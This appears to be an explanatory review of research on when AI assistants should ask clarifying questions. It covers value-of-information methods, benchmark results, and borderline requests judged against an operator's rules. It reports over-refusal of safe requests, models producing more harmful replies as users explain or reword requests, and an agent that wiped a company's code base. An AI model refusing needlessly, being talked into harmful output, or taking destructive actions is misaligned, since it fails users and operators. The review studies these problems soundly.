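Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, developed a method for making this calculation during a conversation. They named it REVOIR, for "Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning". It needs no training, because an existing language model produces all the estimates. In their tests on ambiguous questions, it works as follows:

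1. *Beliefs about intent.* The model lists five things the user might mean and rates from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR converts the ratings into weights that add up to 1.
2. *Simulated answers.* The model writes five possible questions. For each one, it predicts how the user would reply under each of the five meanings. It then updates the weights, drafts a final response, and scores how well that response would serve the user.
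3. *Comparison of asking with acting.* The model also scores the response it could give immediately. REVOIR subtracts the costs from both scores and asks the best question only if asking comes out ahead. After the real user replies, the process starts again.

One question in the tests was who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*. Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. Suppose the model gives the original film a weight of 0.7 and the remake 0.3. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" then earns an average score of 0.7 out of 1. Asking which film the user means would lead to the right actor either way and earn 1, a gain of 0.3 before any penalty for the length of the exchange. In the main tests, messages carried no penalty up to 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. The penalty then rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice those lengths. A short question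 about the film would carry no penalty, so REVOIR would ask it.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it gives a question no credit for leading to a better second question. The method also depends on the model generating the right possibilities in the first step. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) found that even the strongest model tested lacked knowledge of a large share of the valid answers to ambiguous questions. If a model has information about only the 1967 film of *The Jungle Book*, for instance, it has no basis for generating a question about which version a user means.

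The same problem could affect borderline requests. If none of an assistant's simulated answers include the operator objecting to speaking in the mayor's voice, they will all lead to the same action, and the assistant will estimate that asking has no value.

### Breakfast for a simulated user

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an AI agent cooks breakfast in a text-based simulation. The simulated user has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first, and the score is the share of preferences the agent satisfies. The table shows results for users the methods had not encountered.

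| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, without examples of other users | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with examples of other users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Knows the preferences in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

For users whose profiles were among the examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of preferences and the fine-tuned model 44.1%. In both comparisons, REVOIR led by 13 to 15 percentage points and asked roughly a fifth as many questions.

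Not all of this improvement comes from the rule for asking. The version in the table tracked each preference separately. Another version used the same rule but tracked whole sets of preferences, and without examples it satisfied only 33.0% of new users' preferences, slightly less than a model given ordinary instructions (34.3%). So the rule helps only if the assistant tracks the user's likely preferences well. The fine-tuned model also had no incentive to limit its questions, because its developers hadn't included a penalty for asking.

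The gains on ambiguous questions were smaller. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.49 out of 1 for correctness, and REVOIR scored 0.54 to 0.55, depending on its word limit. Even a model that already had the reference answer scored only 0.62 when it answered in its own words.

The researchers also tested whether longer reasoning would make a model ask clarifying questions when it should. They ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort using ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Above the low level, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra effort to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether a question would help.

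Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often handled ambiguity by answering several readings of a question at once. For the question about Santa, it listed actors from four versions of the film. When it was allowed more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise long answers. An assistant can sometimes do something similar with a borderline request, for example by giving advice on satire that the operator would accept however it defines "harmful".

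### Using information gain instead

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a variant of REVOIR called REIGN to test whether the value of an answer matters more than the information in it. REIGN has the same beliefs, candidate questions and costs as REVOIR, but it scores each question by how much the answer would reduce uncertainty about the user's meaning. With Llama-3.1-8B and the largest word budget, REIGN kept asking questions after the answers had stopped improving its response. It asked 9.1 questions per conversation and scored 0.54 for correctness, while REVOIR asked 5.6 and scored 0.55.

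The difference in correctness is small, and REVOIR's main benefit here is that it asks fewer questions. In a variant that let users correct the assistant, REIGN at its best scored 0.58 against REVOIR's 0.57, but REIGN needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

Information gain can still work well when almost everything the assistant might learn is relevant to its task. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a small model that asks questions on behalf of AI agents handling retail and airline requests. Their reward for a question is, in simplified form,

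log P(true goal, given the answer) − log P(true goal, without it),

where P is the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting question can earn less than zero. The researchers knew each simulated user's goal, so they could calculate this during training.

Across five agents, the trained model raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task and added only 0.3 steps overall. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions, and success fell slightly to 23.0%. Information gain probably suits these tasks because a user's goal consists mainly of details the agent needs, such as which item to exchange. Reducing uncertainty about the goal therefore usually improves the decision too.

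More questions didn't always help. In one test, Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions the model could ask. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that too many exchanges clutter the conversation and distract the model.

### Asking first or correcting later

An assistant can also act on its best guess and let the user correct it. Suppose a user asks for a bedtime story that is "not too violent", and there is a 30% chance that the assistant's first draft will be too violent for her. Answering a question beforehand takes 1 unit of effort, and correcting the draft takes 2. She only has to correct the draft if it is too violent, so writing first takes 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units on average, compared with 1 for asking. Acting first is better whenever the chance of a mistake times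 the effort of correcting it is less than the effort of answering a question.

REVOIR can take this into account by simulating the user's correction as well as the answers to its questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it with and without letting the user reject the assistant's answer and explain why. With Llama-3.1-8B and a budget of 300 words for the assistant and 150 for the user, allowing corrections reduced the number of questions from 5.2 to 2.4. Users made 1.2 corrections on average, so the total number of questions and corrections fell to 3.6. With the smallest budget, the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. REIGN's total rose at every budget because it asked nearly as many questions as before and users also made corrections.

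In these tests, a wrong answer earned nothing but did no damage. Some mistakes are harder to undo, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues mention an AI agent that wiped a company's code base. If someone uses the assistant's advice to collect donations in the mayor's name, telling the assistant afterwards that the request was harmful doesn't return the money. Complying in that case still loses 10 points, and at p = 0.3 asking first loses far fewer points on average if the answer is reliable.

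Correction also requires someone who notices the mistake and wants it fixed. The simulated user knew what she had meant, as does a user who asks for a story that is "not too violent". But when the vague word is in the operator's instruction, the user can object to a needless refusal but has little reason to report an overly helpful reply, and the operator isn't there to report it. Corrections therefore reduce the harm from needless refusals but do little about harmful replies.

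Users may overlook a mistake even when they have good reason to correct it. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had people read 89 of the conversations and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. The simulated user had rejected 18 answers, but the human readers accepted 10 of those, including some that conflicted with the meaning the readers were supposed to have in mind. An assistant that expects real users to correct it as often as simulated ones do will rely too much on corrections.

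An operator can make some mistakes correctable by delaying their effects. For example, a staff member could check the draft of the mayor's parody account before the user receives it. If a harmful draft then means a loss of 2 points instead of 10, writing it at p = 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.6 points, plus the time spent checking. The total would be lower than the loss from asking the user first if the checking time counts for less than 0.4 points.

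## Do language models notice borderline cases and ask about them?

To judge whether a question is worth asking, an assistant needs some idea of how likely the operator is to object. That requires recognising that a request is unclear, and the assistant must then ask instead of simply answering. Experiments show that language models, the programs behind such assistants, often recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but seldom ask about it on their own. The more limited evidence on whether they recognise borderline cases of vague words is not encouraging.

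### Recognising ambiguity without asking

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The models answered the questions and, separately, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model then checked which answers contained a clarifying question. The table shows results for five of the ten models.

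| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1 identified three-quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous but asked for clarification on only one in 300. None of the ten models asked for clarification on more than 5%.

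Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so they are worse at recognising ambiguity than the first column suggests. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. The instructions probably account for some of the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. In one setting the researchers asked for a direct answer, and in the other they defined ambiguity and told the model to look for it. The models are old by now, and newer ones may ask more.

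Su and Cardie then gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o also labeled fewer of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous (62.4%, down from 80.3%). The researchers think that models treat a relevant passage as a sign that the question can be answered. But a passage about the 1982 film doesn't show that the user meant that film. Similarly, an assistant can look up Instagram's rules on parody accounts and still not know what its operator meant by "harmful".

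### When a model has to choose

*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) made ten models choose between asking a question and answering. They chose to ask in response to 53% to 89% of unclear opening requests. Its requests and most of its models differed from Su and Cardie's, but the contrast suggests that models can often choose to ask even though they rarely do so by default.

One of the twelve kinds of request in the test comes close to testing for borderline cases. These requests use a word such as "good" without clear criteria, as in "Recommend a good movie." The models asked clarifying questions about 59% to 99% of them. They did much worse on requests with an unclear scope, such as "Tell me about quantum computing", asking about 17% to 86%. However, a user who wants a good film can explain her own taste. The test doesn't show whether a model would notice that a word chosen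 by an operator has borderline cases.

The researchers continued the conversations with six kinds of simulated user and concluded that models tend to answer too early. All ten models chose correctly less often on the second turn than on the first. But some models also asked too much. When a simulated user supplied exactly the missing information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question 63% of the time. When a user declined to clarify, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking 86% of the time. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B asked too little. It correctly answered 97% of the precise users, but also answered most of the vague ones, whom it should have asked for more detail. So simply making a model ask more may reduce premature answers but increase unnecessary questions.

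### What people do

In real conversations, users clear up misunderstandings more often than AI assistants do. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared conversations from two AI services, WildChat and Bing Chat, to conversations in which a person played the assistant, using a model to label each turn. On the AI services, users clarified in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%. Users also asked roughly sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the assistants, meaning questions that build on what the other party has said.

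The threefold difference in clarification is between users and assistants, who have different jobs in a conversation. Human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with AI assistants and 3% with human ones, which is a better sign of trouble than the clarification rate. The AI assistants also gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The researchers caution that the tasks differed, which makes direct comparison difficult.

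Misunderstandings also tended to come in runs. In WildChat, the chance that a user tried to fix a problem in a message was 12% at the start, and 30% if they had also done so in their previous message. An early question might prevent some of these runs, but they could also occur because some tasks are harder.

People don't always ask about unclear wording themselves. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from the game Minecraft, in which an "architect" tells a "builder" how to arrange coloured blocks. Many ambiguous phrases, such as the "that" in "that's perfect", caused no problems. The researchers found only one ambiguous reference that a later clarifying question might have been about. Builders asked more often about missing details of the task ("what color blocks?"), and often built something first, then checked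 with "like that?".

Madge and colleagues gave the same conversations to language models and told them to ask whenever the instructions to the builder might be unclear. The models asked about ambiguous phrases more than people had, and less about the task. The best of them, Llama 3.3 70B, asked five relevant questions about 16 phrases that could refer to more than one thing in the game, while the human builders asked none. In one conversation, a human builder guessed wrong about what "the previous one" meant and had to rebuild, whereas a model asked which block the architect meant.

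The researchers didn't measure whether the models' questions saved effort overall. Guessing is often reasonable in Minecraft because a builder can easily move a misplaced block.

In this study, models tended to ask more questions when they reasoned step by step. Llama 2 13B asked 276 questions normally, 303 when told to think step by step, and 327 when also shown an example of this reasoning. But the example ended in a clarifying question, which may have encouraged the model to ask. In the tests of REVOIR, more reasoning effort did not lead models to ask when they should.

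### Confident answers on opposite sides

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) comes closer to testing vague borders. The study concerns AI agents that have to follow rules written by regulators and other outsiders. Some conditions in these rules, such as "logs are retained for twenty-four months", can be settled by a computer with a fixed check, while others, such as "the disclosure is adequate", need somebody's judgment. Four models sorted conditions into these two groups, and many of the conditions were borderline.

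The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases (kappa 0.92 to 0.99). On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. GPT-4o classified 41 of these conditions as ones a fixed check could settle, while Llama 3.1 70B classified 145 that way. Llama's 145 included 39 of GPT-4o's 41, as would be expected if the two models applied different cut-offs on the same scale.

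Llama was the more cautious model on a set of 73 conditions from the rules for an AI agent that handles credit, so a developer can't simply correct for greater caution in GPT-4o. GPT-4o labelled 62 of the conditions as ones a fixed check could settle. Llama labelled only 48 that way, all but one of which were among GPT-4o's 62. Rhodes suggests that the agent's rules look more mechanical than they are because they mention data fields such as "customer_consent_logged". A program can easily read that field, but if the agent fills it in itself, the entry doesn't prove that the customer consented.

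The models' labels were also inconsistent. When Rhodes put neutral wording around a condition without changing its meaning, Claude Opus changed its label for 33% of the contested conditions and 5% of the clear ones. GPT-4o changed its label for 44% and 7%. Claude Sonnet was fairly stable in this test, but changed its label for 25% of the contested conditions when another model paraphrased them. Llama's rate of label changes did not differ clearly between contested and clear conditions in either test.

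Rhodes concludes that the disagreements are errors rather than a sign of humility about hard cases. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because inconsistent labels are normal near a vague border. The prompt also forbade hedging, so the models couldn't label a condition borderline, and the experiment didn't test whether they could say they were unsure, as a person can.

The task also differs from deciding whether a request is harmful, but an assistant that wrongly thinks a fixed check can settle what is harmful may make a similar mistake. It might check the name of the mayor's account for the word "parody", find it, and never consider whether the operator would still object.

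### Why a model may see no reason to ask

A model that confidently puts a borderline case on one side has no reason to ask about it. In the point values used earlier, a harmful reply loses 10 points, a needless refusal loses 4 and a question loses 1. Suppose the true chance that the operator would object to the labelled parody is 30%. A model that estimates the chance at 5% has an expected loss of 0.5 points if it complies, and one that estimates it at 90% has an expected loss of 0.4 points if it refuses. Asking would lose 1 point, so it looks worse under either estimate.

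At the true figure of 30%, asking a question with a reliable answer would have been the best choice for both models. Both applied the rule for asking correctly and still made opposite decisions. Telling them to ask when unsure wouldn't help, because neither is unsure. Survey respondents who took it for granted that a lamp was furniture were similarly sure.

To look for borderline cases without relying on a model's own confidence, developers could give the same case to several models and have the system ask a question if they disagree. This works only if the models make different mistakes. In Rhodes's study, when all four models classified a condition as one that a fixed check could settle, they were right 97% of the time on the regulatory text, according to reference labels assigned by another model. On the credit agent's rules, where the models tended to make the same mistakes, the figure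 was 83%.

Repeating a question to one model may not help identify borderline cases either. Rhodes had a model read the same records five times and found that its consistency did not distinguish conditions that needed judgement from those that didn't. The test covered only 20 conditions, but it shows a model can make the same doubtful judgement every time.

### Testing a blurred border

Most benchmarks for clarifying questions avoid borderline cases by using requests with a few separate readings. Su and Cardie's ambiguous questions, for instance, had an average of 4.3 specific versions each. A vague word has no such list, because the cutoff for a "harmful" account could be fooling 5 viewers in 100, or 6, or 7.

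Researchers could test whether a model notices borderline cases by giving it a series of requests that differ in one respect, such as how many viewers a fake account would fool. The operator's staff would first classify the requests independently, to show where they disagree. The researchers would then measure how often the model asks a clarifying question about each request. In the made-up results below, two models ask equally often on average, but only Model A asks mainly about the borderline case.

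| Viewers fooled | Staff who call the account harmful | Model A asks | Model B asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 100 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 15 in 100 | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| 60 in 100 | 100% | 0% | 20% |

To test whether a model notices borderline cases, researchers would have to include all the relevant facts in each request. Otherwise, the model might ask about a missing fact, such as what an account is for, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it had noticed the borderline case or only the missing fact. With the facts supplied, a useful question would be about the vague word.

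The researchers could also reword each request and allow the model to answer "this is borderline". This would separate models that express uncertainty when their answers change near the border from models that sound certain each time and don't recognise the instability.

### How training may discourage questions

Su and Cardie suggest that models rarely ask clarifying questions because their training rewards them for answering. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies, then adjust the model to produce replies they would rate highly. If raters prefer complete answers over clarifying questions, the model learns to answer even when it could have recognised the ambiguity. A rater who sees only one reply may undervalue a question, because its benefit comes later in the conversation. Su and Cardie didn't test this explanation by training a model differently.

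Similar incentives may explain why AI assistants often say too much. Shaikh and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised reward models, which predict how people would rate a reply, for favouring long replies. A long reply can cover what the user might have wanted without the assistant having to ask.

Training may also affect whether a model notices borderline cases. Rhodes tested a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and found that it was even more likely than the other four models to judge a fixed check sufficient. It did so for 96% of the conditions in the credit agent's rules, and it made the same mistake about the quality of answers to open-ended questions, especially in mathematics and science. Rhodes suggests that training on problems with checkable answers had taught the model to expect such answers elsewhere. This is a guess based on one small model, so larger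 reasoning models may behave differently.

### Answering several readings at once

An assistant can also handle ambiguity by listing the possible readings and answering each one. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to do this. In one example, a user asks to search a database for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers, so the model gives a database query for each reading.

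The training rewarded the model differently for ambiguous and clear requests. With exact answers, such as database queries, the rewards were:

- ambiguous request: valid answers found / all valid answers;
- clear request: valid answers found / all answers given.

For the film request, a reply with both valid queries scores 1 and a reply with only one scores 0.5. If the user had made clear that the budget applied only to thrillers, a reply with both queries would score 0.5, because one would be unnecessary. The scoring therefore encourages the model to look for other readings but not to invent them.

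On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every valid answer 74% of the time, compared with 4% for the same model given instructions but no training and 18% for a model almost 60 times as large. The trained model also found every valid answer to 61% of ambiguous questions about a passage of text, up from 46% before training. Training the small model to imitate example answers instead yielded only 20%, because the model learned to settle on a single answer. This supports the idea that training can suppress a model's handling of ambiguity, although the experiment tested listing answers, not asking questions.

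The trained model still listed too many answers. On clear questions about a passage, only 41% of the answers it gave were correct. Saparina and Lapata also compared it with an earlier model that asks clarifying questions. The trained model's answers were closer to the correct ones (83.0 against 75.1 on a measure of similarity), but the two were built on different base models, so the comparison doesn't show that listing is better than asking. Saparina and Lapata limited the list to five readings and accept that a question may be more suitable when there are more.

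This limit makes the method hard to apply to a vague word, since nobody can list every possible cut-off. An assistant could group the cut-offs, for example by saying that it will help if the account is clearly labelled and will not otherwise. But it can't safely answer every reading of an instruction to refuse harmful requests, because answering the most permissive reading would give the user help that the operator may have wanted it to refuse. Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, offering too many readings is better than silently choosing one. That makes sense when the danger is misunderstanding the user, but much less when the answer itself is dangerous.

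### Written guidance and deployed agents

Developers can also tell models in writing when to ask. Since at least the February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI has advised its models to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. Mowshowitz lists that edition's defaults in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. "Appropriate" is itself vague, so the model must judge when a request is unclear enough to justify a question.

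OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. A new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

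Context can make some questions unnecessary. If the user has already mentioned a marketing course, the assistant needn't ask what the parody is for. But the user's earlier messages don't show where the operator would draw the line. Su and Cardie also found that extra information can make a model ask less even when a question remains unclear.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. This especially matters for vague words, because clear cases, like the 92 mm apple, do little to narrow the cut-off.

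Some deployed models stop to ask questions. In February 2026, Anthropic published figures for Claude Code, its agent for writing software. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code paused to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. The analysis covered 500,000 interactive sessions, according to chart captions reposted by MarketNews. Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones.

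Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents* reports Anthropic's finding that 35% of Claude Code's pauses were to offer a choice between approaches, 21% were to gather diagnostic information, and only 13% were to clarify vague requests. A programmer can usually answer such questions because the project is her own. The figures can't measure how often Claude Code should have asked but didn't, because it doesn't pause when it fails to notice that a request is unclear.

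## Do clarifications improve how AI systems handle borderline requests?

AI models give users with harmless purposes much more of what they need once the models know those purposes. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which simulated users volunteered their explanations, so it doesn't show how well models do when they have to ask. Some of the models also gave more harmful replies as the conversations went on. In another experiment, models were told to ask about unclear requests but never got answers. Both experiments were about what users want, not what an operator means by "harmful".

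### When users explain a harmless purpose

The request about impersonating a public figure comes from CarryOnBench, a test by Zheng and colleagues. It contains 398 requests that sound harmful, each with a harmless purpose that the user doesn't mention at first. The researchers scripted 5,970 conversations and tried them on 14 models. An AI model played the user, following a script in which it might complain, explain its purpose or rephrase the request. The tested model replied two to six times in each conversation.

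For each request, the researchers made a checklist of information that would serve the harmless purpose without helping anyone do harm. The lists averaged 18 items, and the percentage a model covered measured how much of the user's need it met. A separate model rated each reply for harm from 1 to 5, where 4 or more meant harmful, and a conversation received the score of its most harmful reply.

In their first replies, the models met between 10.5% and 37.6% of users' needs. If users explained their purpose at some point, the figure rose to between 37.0% and 75.2% by the end of the conversation. If they only complained, rephrased the request or said things like "okay", it reached between 15.3% and 49.6%. The table gives simple averages for the 14 models.

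| What the model had to go on | Need met | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, request alone | 24% | 1.7 |
| One reply, request and purpose together | 53% | 2.1 |
| Several replies, purpose never explained | 35% | 2.4 |
| Several replies, purpose explained along the way | 60% | 3.2 |

The two rows with one reply give the clearest comparison because they differ only in whether the model was given the purpose. Models given the purpose met more than twice the share of the need, so without it they had left out information they could have given. A longer conversation gives a model more chances both to cover the checklist and to say something harmful, so the rise from 24% to 60% exaggerates the effect of the explanations.

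Zheng and colleagues stress that 13 of the 14 models gave more over a conversation in which the user offered explanations than in a single reply to a request that stated its purpose. But this compares several replies with one, so it doesn't show that explaining later works better than explaining at the start. An assistant that asked about the purpose before answering would probably do about as well as one that knew it from the start. The experiment didn't test this, because the simulated users offered their explanations whether or not the model asked for them.

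When a user followed up by explaining the purpose of a request, the model's reply covered 16.4 percentage points more of the checklist than its average reply. When the user complained or merely rephrased the request, the reply covered 7.1 points less than average and was no safer. A clarifying question might therefore help by prompting a user to explain instead of complain. The researchers also found that models gave little information after remarks such as "Hmm, let me think", and suggest that models treat a user who pauses as suspicious. A simpler explanation is that such remarks give the model nothing to answer.

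### The cost in harmful replies

Every model produced more harmful content in conversations with explanations than in its first replies, but the increase varied widely. The next table shows the share of conversations with at least one harmful reply, for four of the models.

| Model | First reply only | Whole conversation, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.3% | 22.4% |
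| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Some of this increase comes from the greater number of replies. The judge may also have marked down some appropriate help, because its form included the user's instruction and the model's reply but not the harmless purpose. Neither point explains the large gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B, since both were tested with the same scripts and judge. Qwen3-Next-80B met more of the users' needs than Claude Haiku 4.5 (75.2% against 49.9%), but GPT-5-mini met almost as many (74.8%) and produced a harmful reply in only 27.0% of conversations.

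An initial refusal offered little lasting protection. Zheng and colleagues compared conversations that began with a flat refusal, a partly useful answer or a mostly useful one. With explanations, all three groups finished with average harm scores between 3.0 and 3.3. An operator that tests only first replies could therefore mistake a model that refuses once for one that stays cautious.

How a user explains the purpose also affected the harm score. When the user explained it plainly, the next reply scored 0.32 above the model's average. When the user repeated the request with the purpose built in, the next reply scored 0.84 above. Both approaches helped the user about equally. This suggests that an assistant should ask what the user is trying to do and then work out what would help, rather than invite the user to reword the same request to sound more acceptable.

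### Telling models to ask

A model can refuse more unsafe requests because it has become better at recognising them, or because it now refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these explanations with signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements. *Discriminability*, written d′, measures how well a model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones:

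d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

H is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and FA ("false alarms") is the share of safe requests that it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model that refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often has a d′ of 0.

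Suppose a lenient model refuses 80% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones, while a strict model refuses 95% of unsafe requests and 20% of safe ones. Both have a d′ of 2.49, so they tell the two kinds of request apart equally well. The strict model refuses more of both because it has a lower *refusal threshold*, the point at which a request looks dangerous enough to refuse. The researchers calculate this threshold separately, as −½[z(H) + z(FA)], which gives 0.40 for the lenient model and −0.40 for the strict one.

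Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models 72 system prompts, which are an operator's standing instructions. Some prompts told the model to answer directly where possible, some to refuse unsafe requests, and some to ask when a request was unclear. The average d′, which measures how well a model separates safe from unsafe requests, was 2.28 with prompts to ask and 2.46 with prompts to answer directly. Telling models to clarify therefore didn't improve their sorting, and by this measure made it slightly worse. The prompts had a much larger effect on the refusal threshold.

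But nobody answered the models' questions. The researchers classified a single reply from each model to each request. They counted a clarifying question as a non-refusal, so a model that asked about an unsafe request received the same mark as one that complied with it.

This scoring can penalise a useful question. In a made-up example, a model refuses 90 of 100 unsafe requests and 10 of 100 safe ones, for a d′ of 2.56. It then starts asking clarifying questions about 20 unsafe and five safe requests that it used to refuse. Its refusals fall to 70 and 5, and its d′ falls to 2.17. If truthful answers then led it to refuse all 20 unsafe requests and help with all five safe ones, its final refusals would be 90 and 5, for a d′ of 2.93. The experiment would record the fall to 2.17 but not the later rise to 2.93.

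The result shows that telling a model to ask questions isn't enough to make its first reply more discerning, but it can't show whether the questions help once somebody answers them. To find out, researchers would have to supply answers, some of them dishonest, and score what the model did next.

The prompts did make models ask more often. The researchers' judge classed 47% of replies as clarifying questions when models were prompted to ask, compared with 32% under other prompts. Both figures are far above the 5% or less that Su and Cardie found for ambiguous factual questions, but the tasks were very different. About three-quarters of the requests in the full set came from a test of conflicting instructions. The judge also saw only the reply, without the request.

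### What the user's purpose leaves open

Both experiments judged harm by standards set in advance. CarryOnBench's judge applied one fixed policy, which prohibits, among other things, output that people could use to defraud, mislead or harass others. Gupta and Tanwisuth took their "safe" and "unsafe" labels from existing tests. An operator with a stricter or looser standard might disagree with those judgments, and the scores don't show how often. For example, CarryOnBench would reward a model for helping with the labelled parody of the mayor once the user had explained it, even if the operator's rules forbade speaking in a real person's voice.

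CarryOnBench's selection of requests also favours questions about the case. The harmless purposes came from an earlier collection in which 21 people judged whether each request was safe in a given context. Zheng and colleagues left out three categories, including evading the police and promoting social stereotypes, because the context made little difference to people's judgements. They left out a fourth, crimes involving children, because people judged every request unsafe in any context. The purpose tends to matter for the remaining kinds of request, so explanations would probably settle a smaller share of all the requests that an assistant might refuse.

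In the signal detection study, the vaguest prompts told models to put safety first, while more explicit ones stated conditions for refusing, which is closer to an operator explaining what it means by a vague word. The explicit prompts made models more willing to refuse but hardly changed how well they distinguished requests they should refuse from those they should answer (d′ was 2.35, compared with 2.36 for vague prompts). The conditions were still general, such as refusing requests for harmful or illegal actions. The study didn't test a rule for a specific kind of borderline case, such as whether labelled parodies are acceptable.

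### Asking the person who wrote the rule

No published experiment seems to have tested a model that asks its operator what "harmful" covers when a borderline request arrives. In the closest research, people answer such questions while still writing their rules.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a codebook, or written guide, for labelling the strategies that tutors use. Six models applied an early version to 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, and the researchers identified those on which the models strongly disagreed. A model then turned the disagreements into questions about when each label applies. Experts answered six questions per label, and a model used their answers to rewrite the codebook.

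Models using the best codebook from this process matched the experts' agreed labels 60.5% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a codebook that the experts had revised by themselves over six months. A third method, in which experts labelled some of the disputed remarks and gave their reasons, reached 64.9%. So questions about a word can be useful when the right people answer them, but a decision on a real case, with a reason, may help a model more than an answer to a general question. An operator might find it easier to say what is wrong with a particular parody account than to explain what "harmful" means.

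Assigning tutoring labels differs from judging harm in important ways, because nobody tries to trick the labeller and no user is waiting for a reply. The method also misses mistakes that all the models share, as in Rhodes's study.

Lee and Kahng (2025), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, built a similar system for people who write instructions for AI applications. In one of their examples, a small online community wants to allow slang that a large company's filter would block. The system suggests messages that are likely to be ambiguous under the current instructions and shows how a model handles them. If the writer dislikes the result, she says why, judges a few similar messages, and revises the instructions. In a study with 16 people, those who used the system wrote instructions that were more detailed and set more explicit boundaries than those who used a simpler tool, and the model's behaviour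 matched their intentions better.

The author in that system answers questions about her own word, as an operator would. An earlier project, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), had models ask users about their own vague preferences, either with open-ended questions or by having them judge difficult cases. In both, the person answering had the authority to decide what was meant, which a user lacks when an assistant asks about an operator's word.

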